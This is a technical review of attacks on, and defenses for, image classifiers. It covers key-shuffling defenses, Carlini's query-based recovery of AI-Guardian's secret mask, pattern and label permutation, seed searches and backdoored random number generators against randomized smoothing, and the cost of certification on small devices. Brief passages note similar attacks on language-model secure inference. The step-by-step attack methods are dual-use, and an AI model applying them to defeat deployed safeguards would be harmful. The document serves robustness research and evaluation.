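With LoRA, the version with the most keys was the easiest to attack, and the attacker needed only one wrong key. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA doesn't fully adapt the model's first layer to the shuffle. The two LoRA models also share nearly all their weights, which may be another reason the attack transfers so well.

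The fully fine-tuned models did far better, but the test may overstate their robustness. Attacking the public model left 78.7% to 78.8% accuracy, and an attacker who copied the defense was slightly less successful, so the copy was probably a poor source of perturbations, as it was for LINAC. MaungMaung and colleagues also didn't give the attacker the defended model's weights, so he couldn't have used the bypass attack.

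Different keys can also have the same effect on certain inputs. If a perturbation raises all 48 values in a block by the same amount, every shuffle leaves it unchanged. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) exploits a similar weakness in language models. It studies systems that take the intermediate results a model stores while reading a prompt and secretly shuffle them in blocks of $b$ rows. Each block has $b!$ possible orders, but if the attacker sends the same token repeatedly, most rows are identical and he can distinguish only $b$ cases. The secrets recovered from one such calibration also worked on later requests until the system changed its key.

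Designers sometimes acknowledge this limit. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) uses a key to reorder a network's internal channels so that attackers can't find the weights worth tampering with. A layer with 64 channels has over $10^{89}$ possible orders, but the paper doesn't claim cryptographic secrecy and assumes that something else protects the key.

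### The AI-Guardian case

AI-Guardian, a defense from a leading security conference in 2023, has three secrets. The first is a mask $M$ of zeros and ones that marks which pixels to keep. The second is a pattern $Z$ that replaces the other pixels. The third is a permutation $P$ of the labels, under which "3" might become "7". The transformation is

$$t(x) = M \cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z.$$

The designers train one network $f$ to do two jobs. On an ordinary picture it gives the correct label $y$, and on a transformed picture it gives the permuted label $P(y)$. To classify a picture, the server applies the transformation, runs the network, and reverses the permutation:

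$$g(x) = P^{-1}\big[f(t(x))\big].$$

A perturbation that makes $f$ mislabel ordinary pictures shouldn't have the same effect on transformed ones. The designers claimed 98% robustness. They assumed that the attacker had $f$ and its gradients and could send pictures to the defended model and read its scores, but they argued that he would have to hack the server to get the secrets.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three without hacking anything. He worked on MNIST, with pictures of 28 by 28 pixels:

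1. **The mask.** He sent a black picture, then 784 more, each with a different pixel turned white. If the scores didn't change, the server had replaced that pixel, so it belonged to the pattern. The 785 queries identified one mask out of $2^{784}$.
2. **The label permutation.** This took no queries. Training had taught $f$ to change "3" to "7" when it saw the secret pattern, so a small change that turns threes into sevens is unusually easy to find. Carlini ran ten steps of PGD for every pair of labels, looking for one perturbation that worked on many pictures, and chose the easiest target for each label.
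3. **The pattern.** With the mask and permutation known, he adjusted a guess at $Z$ by gradient descent until his copy of the defended model gave the same scores as the server. Each query returns ten scores, so about 78 queries provide enough equations for 784 unknown pixels, and he could reuse the queries from the first step.

He tested each step on 100 models with random secrets, and each step recovered its secret perfectly on all 100. With all three secrets, the attacker has the complete defended model and can run ordinary PGD on it.

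On the official models, under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong label 92% of the time. Carlini summarizes the result as a cut in robustness from 98% to 8%. He doesn't explain the 8%, but it is probably the share of attempts that failed to produce the chosen label. Those attempts must still have produced a wrong label, since robust accuracy was 0%.

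The designers reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even with a budget of 2.0, twice the full range of pixel values. Every attack should succeed at that budget, so the result was a clear warning that something was wrong with the evaluation. They also never tried to extract the secrets, although their threat model allowed the necessary queries. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under Carlini's direction, though he thinks he could have written it faster himself.

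### When the key is on the attacker's device

AI-Guardian's designers kept the secrets on a server, AprilPyone and Kiya's first paper recommends the same for the key, and Taran and colleagues assume protected servers or special chips. But an app that runs on the attacker's phone has to shuffle each picture before classifying it, so it must hold the key in memory in usable form. The THEMIS researchers copied even encrypted models out of app memory, and the key, a list of 48 numbers, is much smaller than a model.

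The attacker can recover the key without finding the list, by recording what enters the transformation and what comes out. One picture with 48 different values in a block is enough to recover the whole order. Any picture is enough to recover a bit-flipping key, because $v$ and $255-v$ are never equal. Taran and colleagues concede that an attacker who can see the transformation's output can easily discover the key, or can train a differentiable substitute for the transformation and not need the key. The networks behind these keys had no adversarial training, so ordinary PGD should then reduce their accuracy to almost zero.

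**One key per device.** Taran and colleagues, and later MaungMaung and colleagues, propose giving each device its own key and a network trained for that key. An attacker who extracts the key and weights from his own phone still lacks those on the victim's phone, so he has to rely on attacks transferring from his model to the victim's. This doesn't help when the device is meant to restrain its owner, because the owner attacks the copy he has.

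Whether perturbations transfer between devices depends on how the company trains the models. The LoRA results suggest that if the company used LoRA to save compute, an attacker who had opened one phone could fool the models on the others. Full fine-tuning might prevent this, but it took about 900 minutes on four A100 chips, or 60 chip-hours, for each key. Giving a million phones separate keys would take 60 million chip-hours, and replacing a leaked key means training again. The company could share a few hundred keys across all the phones, but an attacker who extracted one would then have the exact model on thousands of others. He could also buy several phones and attack all their models at once. Perturbations made using ten LINAC substitutes together did modestly more damage than those made using any one of them.

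**Secure hardware.** Many processors have an isolated area whose memory the rest of the device can't read. If that area only applies the key and returns the shuffled picture to the main processor, the attacker sees the picture before and after and can work out the shuffle. The hardware would also have to run at least part of the network. The first layer alone may not be enough, since an attacker who knows its weights can often work out its input from its output. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) attacks a system that reveals shuffled intermediate values. It suggests a similar remedy, computing more of the network in private so that the attacker never sees both the input and the output of a linear layer.

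Some chips avoid storing a key by deriving it from tiny manufacturing differences in a circuit called a physically unclonable function (PUF). In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025), such a key scrambles a network's weights rather than its inputs. Without attacking the circuit itself, the attack guesses the key one bit at a time and keeps each guess that slightly improves the scrambled model's accuracy on MNIST, much as the search for bit-flipping keys did. It recovered 85% of the key within a couple of minutes and restored the model to up to 93% accuracy, compared with 96% for the original. The work grows only in proportion to the key's length, so a longer key would barely slow the attacker.

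Hardware that ran the whole network in private could hide the weights as well as the key, leaving the owner with only the device's answers. If the weights leaked elsewhere, such as from the company's servers, the bypass attack would still work, because it doesn't use the device until the perturbation is ready. The owner can also query his device as often as he likes. Labels alone would reveal less than the scores that exposed AI-Guardian's mask, but he could still use labels to refine a perturbation. Neither AprilPyone and Kiya nor Rusu and colleagues tested an attacker like this, because both assume he cannot get the defended model's answers to inputs he chooses.

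## Who controls the randomness on the attacker's own device

A device that draws fresh random numbers has no secret key for its owner to extract, but the owner may be able to control its random number generator. Whether that matters depends on whose device runs the model. A scammer who sends an altered picture to a stranger's phone has to finish the picture before the phone draws its random numbers, but someone trying to get past an age check on his own phone can interfere with the draw, unless the numbers are generated in protected hardware or on the company's server.

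### When the device belongs to someone else

The guarantees still hold when the model runs on a stranger's phone. Average accuracy over the draws correctly measures the attacker's chance on one try, though he may get more than one. A smoothing certificate is as reliable as its proof. The theorems about randomized ensembles also hold, because they assume that the attacker can't influence the draw, and here he can't. Dbouk and Shanbhag call this assumption "crucial" and build it into their definition, in which the device picks a model independently of the input.

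The draw also has to be unpredictable. A pseudorandom number generator computes its whole sequence from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed and the code can compute every draw. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys how machine-learning software chooses seeds. Most of it gets an unpredictable value from the operating system, but Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default, and PyTorch uses the system time on 32-bit Windows. JAX requires the programmer to supply a seed, and a programmer who wants repeatable results may choose a constant. If an app starts from the same constant at every launch, the attacker can compute the noise for the first picture before the app classifies it.

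A seed based on the time gives the attacker less information. If he knows when the app started to within a ten-second window, and the clock counts microseconds, he has ten million candidate seeds. He can search that many if he can see output that identifies the right one, but he can't attack them all at once.

Knowing the random draw helped a great deal in Liu and Wei's attack on DiffPure, but Lucas and colleagues found that it made almost no difference against randomized smoothing. This puzzled them, because an attacker who knows the noise only has to fool the noisy copies of the input made with it. They used the version of PGD from Cohen and colleagues' paper, which is older than SmoothAdv, so a stronger attack might have shown a difference.

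### What an owner can do

The device's owner can restart the app until he gets an answer he likes, which takes no skill. With more effort, he can read the random seed or set it himself. Almost all the software Prabhu and colleagues surveyed lets the calling program choose the seed.

An attacker who owns the device can also replace the random number generator. Python lets a running program swap one function for another in memory, without changing any files. RNGGuard, a defense by Prabhu and colleagues, loads before the machine-learning library and uses this feature to replace insecure random functions with better ones. The owner can use the same feature to put worse functions back or to replace RNGGuard itself. RNGGuard was designed to defend against outsiders and dishonest software suppliers, and it can't stop the person who runs the program from weakening the randomness.

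An attacker who controls the random draw can remove whatever a randomized ensemble gained by mixing classifiers. In Meunier and colleagues' example with cats and dogs, the attacker moves every cat to $+1$, makes the device use classifier B, and raises the error rate from 3/4 back to 1. With the Boosted Adversarial Training pair, the attacker reduces the accuracy to zero by always selecting the fragile second network. In general, the attacker succeeds on every picture for which he can fool at least one member of the ensemble.

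If the device's owner can change the app's code, he can make it report "adult" for every face without an adversarial example. Control of the randomness is therefore a separate problem only when something protects the answer but not the random number generator. For example, a protected program might sign its own answers but get its random numbers from an operating system that the owner controls.

### Searching for a seed

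Suppose the device adds noise to a picture, and the network gives the wrong one of two labels on 20% of noisy copies. If the device uses one copy, the owner needs five seeds on average to find one that produces an error. If it takes a majority vote over 11 copies, at least six must be wrong, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{j=6}^{11} \binom{11}{j}\, 0.2^{\,j}\; 0.8^{\,11-j} \approx 0.0117,$$

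so he needs about 86 seeds. He can search on his own computer with a copy of the model, then set the winning seed on the device. Unlike someone who resubmits a picture and hopes for a better draw, he has no failed attempts for anyone to notice.

The vote protects the device much less if the attacker can choose each copy's noise separately. He can then test draws one at a time, keep those that give the vote he wants, and stop when he has a majority.

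| Copies per vote | Wrong votes needed | Seeds tried on average | Model runs to find a seed | Model runs if he picks each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 6 | 86 | about 940 | 30 |
| 100 | 51 | about 190 billion | about 19 trillion | 255 |

A vote over 100 copies therefore defeats a seed search on this picture, but it doesn't stop an owner who has replaced the random number generator. The owner can also make the seed search easier by altering the picture first. If he raises the error rate on single copies from 20% to 40%, the right label is still well ahead, but a vote over 100 copies fails for about one seed in 60.

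Cohen and colleagues' rule for abstaining limits seed searches. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the owner needs at least 1,000 seeds on average to get a label other than the true majority, whatever the picture. Setting $\alpha$ to one in a billion would make the search impractical for most people. But the leading label would then need 81 of 100 votes instead of 67, and a device would abstain more than half the time on a picture whose votes are right 80% of the time. Taking more votes would fix that but require more model runs.

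### Why the certificate doesn't cover chosen noise

The smoothing theorem concerns the probability $p_A$ that the base classifier answers $A$ under Gaussian noise. The device estimates a lower bound on $p_A$ from its votes, and this bound is valid only if the noise is drawn independently from that Gaussian. If the owner picks the draws, the votes are no longer evidence about $p_A$. In the example with a 20% error rate, the true majority label is correct, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ it stays correct for every perturbation shorter than 0.42. An owner who picks the draws can still make the device misclassify the unaltered picture, without contradicting the theorem.

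An owner who replaces the generator can also forge the certificate. If his generator always returns zero, the device classifies 100,000 identical copies, gets a unanimous vote, and reports a radius of 1.9, the largest it can report at that noise level. He can also choose "noise" that turns the camera's picture into a different one, which the device then certifies instead.

Searching for seeds damages a certificate much less. With $\alpha = 0.001$, at most one randomly chosen seed in 1,000 produces a bound above the true $p_A$, and the excess is usually small. To certify a label that gets 20% of the votes on average, an attacker would need a seed that gives it more than half of the votes from 100,000 copies, which won't happen by chance.

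### Changing one bit in 64

Someone can also tamper with a generator before the device reaches its owner. Dahiya and colleagues studied an attacker who controls only the source of random numbers and wants the victim to trust false certificates. In cryptography, the NSA had already promoted a generator with a backdoor, Dual_EC_DRBG, which the security company RSA made the default in one of its libraries.

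The attacks alter PCG64, the default random number generator in NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing. PCG64 produces 64-bit integers, and NumPy turns each into a Gaussian number. Eight bits select a range of values, one bit sets the sign, and the other 55 determine the position within the range. The strongest attack always sets the sign bit to positive. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise then raises every value in the picture by 0.2 on average and never lowers any. It also varies less than real Gaussian noise, which probably explains why the votes often agreed more.

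The test used 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with 10,000 noisy copies each. Among pictures that kept their label, the attack overstated the radius by at least half for 28% and understated it for 24%. The largest overstatement was a factor of 81, but no radius can exceed 0.80 at this noise level and sample size, so that picture's radius without the attack was at most 0.01. Smaller overstatements on ordinary pictures matter more. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' attacks succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice the radius.

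According to the paper's abstract, the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency, failed to detect the attack. The results support this only for weaker versions of the attack and short samples. If one bit in 64 is always zero, a million bits contain about 7,800 fewer ones than expected, while chance variation is about 500. So the strongest version failed the simplest test, which counts zeros and ones, on all 1,000 samples of that length. It also lowered the smoothed classifier's accuracy from 75% to 63%.

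A weaker version changes the sign of only every fifth negative number, and it overstated the radius by at most a factor of 18. It passed the counting test on 299 of 1,000 samples of a million bits each, while a good generator should pass on at least 980. The tests were unreliable at detecting it only in samples of up to about 100,000 bits. That is enough for about 1,560 random numbers, roughly half the noise for one copy of one CIFAR-10 picture, whereas a certificate with 10,000 copies uses nearly 2 billion bits. A defender therefore has plenty of data to detect the tampering but not enough time, since running the full set of tests takes hours.

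Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the Gaussian numbers as well as the raw bits. Testing the Gaussian numbers often detects attacks with far less data, though no single test detected every attack. One attack that made small values more common passed a standard normality test on 5,000 numbers, yet it inflated radii by up to a factor of six.

### Better generators

A cryptographic generator produces numbers that nobody can feasibly distinguish from true randomness without knowing its internal state, so someone who has seen past draws can't compute the next one. Passing statistical tests is a weaker property, because numbers can look random and still be predictable. Dahiya and colleagues call NumPy's PCG64 cryptographically secure, but Prabhu and colleagues correctly say that none of NumPy's generators are.

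Few machine-learning tools offer a cryptographic random number generator. Prabhu and colleagues found only one that works with PyTorch, and nobody had updated it since 2021. Dahiya and colleagues warn that mixing fresh randomness into a pool for every draw, as cautious cryptographic software does, takes several thousand instructions per number. Seeding a cipher once and using its output takes much less computation. A cryptographic generator keeps attackers from predicting the random numbers on someone else's phone, but an attacker who owns the phone can still read the seed or replace the random number function.

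Testing the numbers as the device produces them might reveal a replaced generator, but it is slow. On a server, RNGGuard's tests increased the time to produce 1,000 Gaussian numbers from 0.016 to 1.58 milliseconds. At that rate, generating and testing the noise for one CIFAR-10 certificate with 100,000 copies would take about eight minutes, compared with five seconds without the tests. Prabhu and colleagues reduced the testing time during training by checking only every tenth sequence, but an attacker who knew the schedule could program the generator to produce acceptable numbers only when they would be tested.

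### Seeds computed from the picture

A device can compute its seed from the picture $x$ and a secret key $K$:

$$r = H_K(x).$$

Here $H_K$ is a keyed hash, a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The same picture always gets the same noise, so restarting the app doesn't change it. Hashing a picture takes far less time than running a network on it.

The owner can still get new noise by changing the picture. Raising or lowering one value in a CIFAR-10 picture by a single step gives 6,144 variants that look identical, and in the example he needs only about 86 to beat a vote over 11 copies. A limit on the number of pictures would stop him, because without the key he has to try each variant on the device. But if he extracts the key, he can search offline and submit only the variant that works. So a protected chip must hold the hash's key and prevent him from substituting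 his own seed.

Certificates can remain reliable under this arrangement if the key stays secret. After the attacker tries $k$ different pictures, the chance that any certificate is false is at most $k\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at one in a billion, the chance of a false certificate after a million pictures is at most 0.1%, and the largest possible radius with 100,000 copies is still $3.5\sigma$.

### Secure hardware and attestation

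If a secure chip sends random numbers to an ordinary app, the device's owner can replace them on the way, so the protected area has to generate the noise, run the model, count the votes and deliver the answer. PyTorch can do part of this inside Intel SGX, an isolated area on some processors, where it gets its seed from the area's own software rather than the operating system. But running a network dozens of times per picture is demanding for hardware that often has little protected memory.

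Dahiya and colleagues note that hardware generators can fail in ways that software can't easily detect, and that their output may depend on conditions such as the environment around the chip. Nobody can replay a hardware generator's draws to check a disputed answer unless the device records them.

Remote attestation lets a server check which program is running on the device. The chip signs a statement that identifies the program and includes a new number from the server, so the owner can't reuse an old statement. The server accepts answers only from an approved program. This requires a network connection, trust in the chip's manufacturer, and a server that controls something it can withhold, such as access to an account. Attestation doesn't help if an app only decides which pictures to show on the owner's screen, because no server uses the result.

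Attestation verifies which program is running, but not whether its inputs are genuine. The device's owner can hold a photograph in front of the camera, or supply bad random numbers if the program gets them from outside the protected area. The owner can also run an approved program repeatedly unless the hardware or server counts the runs. Someone who extracts a chip's signing key may be able to forge attestations from that chip.

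A server can instead supply the seed. Before receiving it, the device sends a hash that commits the owner to a picture, so that he can't tailor the picture to the seed. The server has to count every commitment as a try, or he could claim a lost connection and try again whenever he disliked the result. If the device then runs the model correctly with that seed, the guarantees are the same as on a stranger's phone.

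To check the phone's answer, the server needs the picture and has to run the model itself, which defeats much of the purpose of running it on the phone. If the server checked only a random 1% of answers, an owner who cheated 69 times would still have about a 50% chance of not being caught. Small differences in arithmetic between the phone and the server could also make an honest answer look false when the vote is close.

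### Draws fixed at the factory

The company can also remove the random number generator from the device. It samples the random draws honestly, stores them with the model, and has every device take a majority vote over those draws. The owner then has no seed to choose, and a check that the model file is genuine also covers the draws. If there are enough draws, they don't need to be secret, because the theorem in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* covers every allowed perturbation at once, including one made with full knowledge of the draws.

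"Enough" is a very large number. If the original classifier errs with probability below $1/2 - \eta$ on every allowed version of a picture, the theorem asks for

$$t = \frac{100}{\eta^2}\,\log\frac{|A|}{\delta}$$

draws, where $|A|$ is the number of allowed versions and $\delta$ is the chance of an unlucky set of draws. On CIFAR-10, where $\log|A|$ is about 8,700, the device would need about 14 million model runs per picture even with $\eta = 0.25$. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

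In the paper's experiment, 11 networks, each trained with its own fixed random filters, kept 63.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 62.5% for one network that voted over 30 fresh random draws. Both versions did better under AutoAttack, at 67.0% and 65.9% respectively. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, which suggests that the evaluation was weak and that the small advantage of fixed draws may not be real. A company using this method must store 11 networks on each device, and a device owner who can change the app's answer can still bypass all of them.

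## What does smoothing cost on phones and embedded hardware?

Smoothing stores only one network but has to run it many times on every picture. Certifying a radius for one picture commonly takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs, while returning only the majority label takes far fewer. Cohen and colleagues used 100 runs to label each ImageNet photograph, which took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy. Certifying one photograph with 100,000 runs took 110 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

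Most devices don't need to compute a certificate. The smoothed classifier resists small perturbations whether or not anyone computes a radius, so a developer can certify a test set once on a server and have the phones run only the majority vote. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test photographs would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics card, according to *RRISE*. The CIFAR-10 test set would take about 42 hours, at 15 seconds per picture. A device needs to compute a radius itself only if it acts on the result, for example by refusing to unlock a door unless the prediction would stay the same under any perturbation of length up to 0.5.

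A smoothed classifier abstains more often when it runs fewer passes per image. On unaltered ImageNet photographs with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 passes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With ten passes or fewer it would always abstain, because even a unanimous vote of ten is not statistically significant at that $\alpha$.

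### Passes, radii and seconds

The number of passes also limits the radius a device can certify, even when every copy gets the same label. The table shows this limit for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99.9% confidence, and the running time on two small computers. Lin and colleagues measured the times in the last row on CIFAR-10 images. The other times are estimates based on the assumption that running time is proportional to the number of passes.

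| Passes | Largest radius | ResNet110 on a Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet on a Raspberry Pi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.09 s | 0.7 s |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.9 s | 6.9 s |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 9.2 s | 69 s |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 91.8 s | 690.9 s |

The Jetson is a small NVIDIA computer with a graphics chip, while the Raspberry Pi ran everything on its ordinary processor. Running time also depends on the network. SqueezeNet took 33.3 seconds on the Jetson, and ShuffleNet, another compact network, took 240.2 seconds on the Pi. A 100-pass vote would take about 0.03 seconds with SqueezeNet on the Jetson and 0.24 seconds with ShuffleNet on the Pi.

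The estimates for small votes are probably a little low, since a device has fixed overhead for each picture and large batches use a graphics chip more efficiently. The error may be similar to the one in Cohen's ImageNet times, where scaling down the 110 seconds for 100,000 passes predicts 0.11 seconds for 100 passes, but the actual time was 0.15. The estimates are also for small pictures. A network for full-size photographs would take much longer per pass, though a phone with a dedicated AI chip might be faster than either computer.

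Lin and colleagues measured time but not energy. As a rough guide, a certificate that takes 690.9 seconds on a device drawing 5 watts would use about 1 watt-hour. A 15 watt-hour phone battery could therefore power about 15 certificates, or 15,000 votes of 100 passes each.

Memory is less of a problem. A noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture takes about 12 kilobytes when stored as 32-bit numbers, and the device can discard each copy after classifying it. Processing many copies at once is faster but takes more memory, because the device must hold the network's intermediate values for every copy in the batch. The Jetson had about 7.4 GiB of memory and the Pi about 3.7 GiB.

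### Using fewer passes

The simplest way to reduce computation is to accept a smaller certified radius. Seferis and colleagues argue that a device can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual with minimal loss. Suppose the leading label wins 90% of the votes and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The certified radius is 0.63 with 100,000 samples, 0.56 with 1,000, and 0.38 with 100. In this example, using 100 times fewer samples shrinks the radius by only about 11%, but using 1,000 times fewer shrinks it by about 40%.

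At small sample sizes, the certified radius also depends on whether the device counts votes or averages the network's confidence scores, a distinction Cullen and colleagues make. For averaged scores they use Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2n)}$ from the average. With 100 passes the margin is 0.19, so even a network with perfect confidence on every copy could certify a radius of only 0.43, compared with 0.75 from counting votes.

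Another approach is to run more passes on the images that need them. A radius of 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.5$ requires the leading label to win at least 84% of noisy passes. If the label's true share is close to 100%, 40 unanimous votes are enough to show that it meets this threshold, but if its true share is 85%, about 16,000 votes are needed. In 2022, Chen and colleagues proposed a method that sets the sample size separately for each input.

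A device can't simply compute the usual Clopper–Pearson bound after every vote and stop when it likes the answer, because each look gives luck another chance. Voracek's 2024 method uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with the stated probability. The device can then check after every vote and stop as soon as the bound is good enough. Lin and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary sampling on a server-class graphics chip, using networks trained with noise:

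| Sampling | CIFAR-10, time per picture | CIFAR-10, certified at 0.5 | ImageNet, time per picture | ImageNet, certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 100,000 passes | 9.8 s | 41.4% | 123.5 s | 45.4% |
| Chosen per input | 6.6 s | 39.3% | 109.9 s | 41.0% |
| Confidence sequence | 1.2 s | 40.9% | 24.9 s | 45.6% |

The confidence sequence is clearly better because it saves more time and loses almost no certified accuracy. With the same eightfold speedup, SqueezeNet on the Pi would still take about 85 seconds per picture. Because the time now depends on the picture, an attacker could drain the battery by sending pictures near the threshold, so the device would still need a limit on passes.

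### Smaller numbers and noisy chips

Phones often run quantized networks, which store their weights as 8-bit integers to save time and memory. A quantized network is still a valid base classifier, but it's a different one, so the original network's certificates don't automatically apply to it.

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reuse those certificates instead of starting again. They run the quantized network on some of the same noisy copies that the original saw, and compute an upper bound $\zeta$ on how often the two disagree. The leading label must then win at least $\underline{p_A} - \zeta$ of the quantized network's votes, which gives a radius of

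$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A} - \zeta).$$

For 8-bit versions of two ResNets, the average $\zeta$ was 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet. With $\underline{p_A} = 0.90$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\zeta = 0.01$, the radius falls only from 0.64 to 0.61. The method saves passes because rare events take fewer samples to measure. Estimating a share to within half a percentage point takes about 41,500 samples if the true share is 5%, but 216,900 if it is 50%. When $\underline{p_A}$ is close to 1, this advantage disappears and the method goes back to ordinary sampling.

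The method made certification up to 4.1 times as fast and stored less than 2 MB of random seeds. But it needs an earlier certificate for the same picture, so a developer can use it to compare several compressed versions of a model on a test set, but a phone can't use it on a photograph it has just taken.

A designer might also do all the arithmetic in integers, including the noise. The theorem still holds if the device rounds after adding Gaussian noise, since the rounding then counts as part of the base classifier. It doesn't cover noise that comes only in whole steps, because that isn't Gaussian. Electrical noise inside a chip takes no computation to generate, but it usually enters the weights or activations, while the proof requires noise of a known distribution added to the image. A designer who relied on it would need a different proof, as well as evidence that the noise keeps the same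 distribution as the chip warms up or ages.

### Predicting the certificate in one pass

The network that *RRISE* trains to predict the vote shares needs only one pass per picture. It starts as a copy of the base classifier, and only its final part changes during training. Its certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of sampling's, and after about 100,000 pictures it had saved as much computation as its preparation required. A company with a million phones would process that many pictures quickly.

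The predictor is itself an ordinary deterministic network, so an attacker who holds its weights can run PGD on it to raise the predicted vote share of a wrong label. The guarantee doesn't cover the resulting image, because it holds only on average over ordinary images.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* presents ProxC, a method that handles perturbed pictures better. ProxC adds noise to a picture once and approves the picture if the network's confidence passes a threshold. The designers set the threshold so that, on average, ProxC approves at most 5% of future pictures after an attack within the radius has changed their label. This holds even if the attacker has the weights, as long as he doesn't control the inference or know the noise in advance.

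The quick check takes one pass and the label comes from a vote over 50 more, for a total of 51 passes, compared with 2,000 for ordinary smoothing in the same test. On ImageNet, ProxC certified 48.5% of photographs correctly at a radius of 0.14, while ordinary smoothing certified 56.1%. At a radius of 0.5, ProxC certified 28.0% and ordinary smoothing 47.6%. A second version runs the full procedure whenever the quick check rejects a photograph. This recovers the lost certifications but takes an average of 829 passes at a radius of 0.14.

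The 5% figure is an average over randomly drawn pictures. An attacker who can choose which picture to alter may concentrate on those that ProxC handles badly, so the guarantee is more useful for auditing a large collection of pictures than for securing a lock.

Some networks provide a certificate for each picture in one pass, without noise. Their designers limit how fast the outputs can change as the picture changes, so a large enough gap between the top two scores proves that no small perturbation can reverse them. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, the best such network in the same comparison, LipNeXt-2B, certified 41.2%, and a small vision transformer certified 21.7%. These results are well below smoothing's, but the networks use no random numbers, so an owner gains nothing by controlling the random number generator.

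### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues claim a much larger saving. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, took 1.4 seconds for SqueezeNet on the Raspberry Pi instead of 690.9, a 494-fold speedup. For ResNet110 on the Jetson, the time fell from 91.8 seconds to 2.8. The method never runs the network on a noisy picture:

1. It runs the network on the clean picture and computes how fast the network's internal features change with each pixel value.
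2. It assumes that the features change in a straight line as noise is added, and treats the resulting scores as Gaussian.
3. It replaces that Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of class probabilities that add up to 1.
4. It draws 100,000 sets, counts how often the leading label comes out on top, and turns the count into a radius with the Clopper–Pearson bound and Cohen's formula.

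The draws in the last step take little compute because each is just ten numbers for CIFAR-10. But the theorem concerns the network's real behavior under noise, and the bound covers only the sampling error in drawing from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real behavior.

Suppose each picture is a point on a line, and a network's score for "cat" minus its score for "dog" is $1 - z^2$, where $z$ is the signed distance from the original picture. The slope at the original is zero, so a straight-line approximation there is constant and outputs "cat" for every noisy copy. With noise of standard deviation 2, the real network outputs "cat" only when $z$ is between $-1$ and 1, which happens 38% of the time. The smoothed classifier therefore outputs "dog", and taking more samples from the approximation can't reveal the error.

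An approximation can support a valid certificate if its error is bounded. If the approximate vote share $\tilde p_A$ exceeds the true share $p_A$ by at most $t$, the device can certify with the lower bound $\tilde p_A - t$. Ugare's $\zeta$ works this way, but measuring it requires running the network on noisy images. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the Dirichlet distribution and its Gaussian approximation, but the bound assumes that the scores vary little, contains a constant that the certification procedure never computes, and leaves out the error from treating the network as linear. That error is likely to be large, since noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves a CIFAR-10 image by an $\ell_2$ distance of about 28.

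The paper's own results show that the error is large. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a network trained without noise, ordinary sampling certified only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 0, where the correct label must win just over half of the noisy passes. For the same kind of network, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported 81.1% at a radius of 0.5, where the correct label must win 84% of them. With 100,000 passes, sampling would almost never miss a label that wins 84% of the time, so the new method must have overstated the vote share on at least 72.7% of the pictures. At a radius of 1.0, the paper reported 75.2%, which would require the correct label to win 97.7% of passes.

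The effect of training with noise is another reason for caution about Laplace-Bridged Smoothing's estimates. This training raised the accuracy that sampling could certify at radius 0 from 8.4% to 63.4%, because the network had learned to recognize noisy pictures, but it slightly lowered the accuracy that Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported. Lin and colleagues explain that noise training makes the scores less separated and their approximation less accurate. Even so, an estimate of robustness to noise shouldn't have fallen after the network became more robust.

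So the 494-fold speedup compares the time needed for a valid certificate with the time needed for an invalid one. In the 1.4 seconds the method takes on the Pi, the Pi could make about 200 real passes, enough to certify a radius of up to 0.9 for a network trained with noise. In 2.8 seconds, the Jetson could make about 3,000, enough to certify a radius of up to 1.4.

### What the same hardware could run instead

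The table compares the main options, assuming that every network takes as long per pass as SqueezeNet did on the Pi.

| Defense | Models stored | Passes per picture | Time on the Pi | Certified radius for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 1 | 1 | 0.007 s | No |
| Four networks, one drawn at random | 4 | 1 | 0.007 s | No |
| Four networks, averaged | 4 | 4 | 0.03 s | No |
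| Smoothing, label only | 1 | 100 | 0.7 s | No |
| Smoothing with a certificate | 1 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 7 to 691 s | Yes |

DiffPure with a 128-copy vote would be far slower than the first four. At about 100 denoising steps per copy, it would run a diffusion model about 12,800 times per picture and still provide no certificate.

The averaged ensemble takes little computation compared with smoothing, but Dbouk and Shanbhag found that a larger adversarially trained network could match such ensembles in both robustness and computation. Picking one of the four networks at random is as fast as running a single network, but the gain was only 3 to 4 points.

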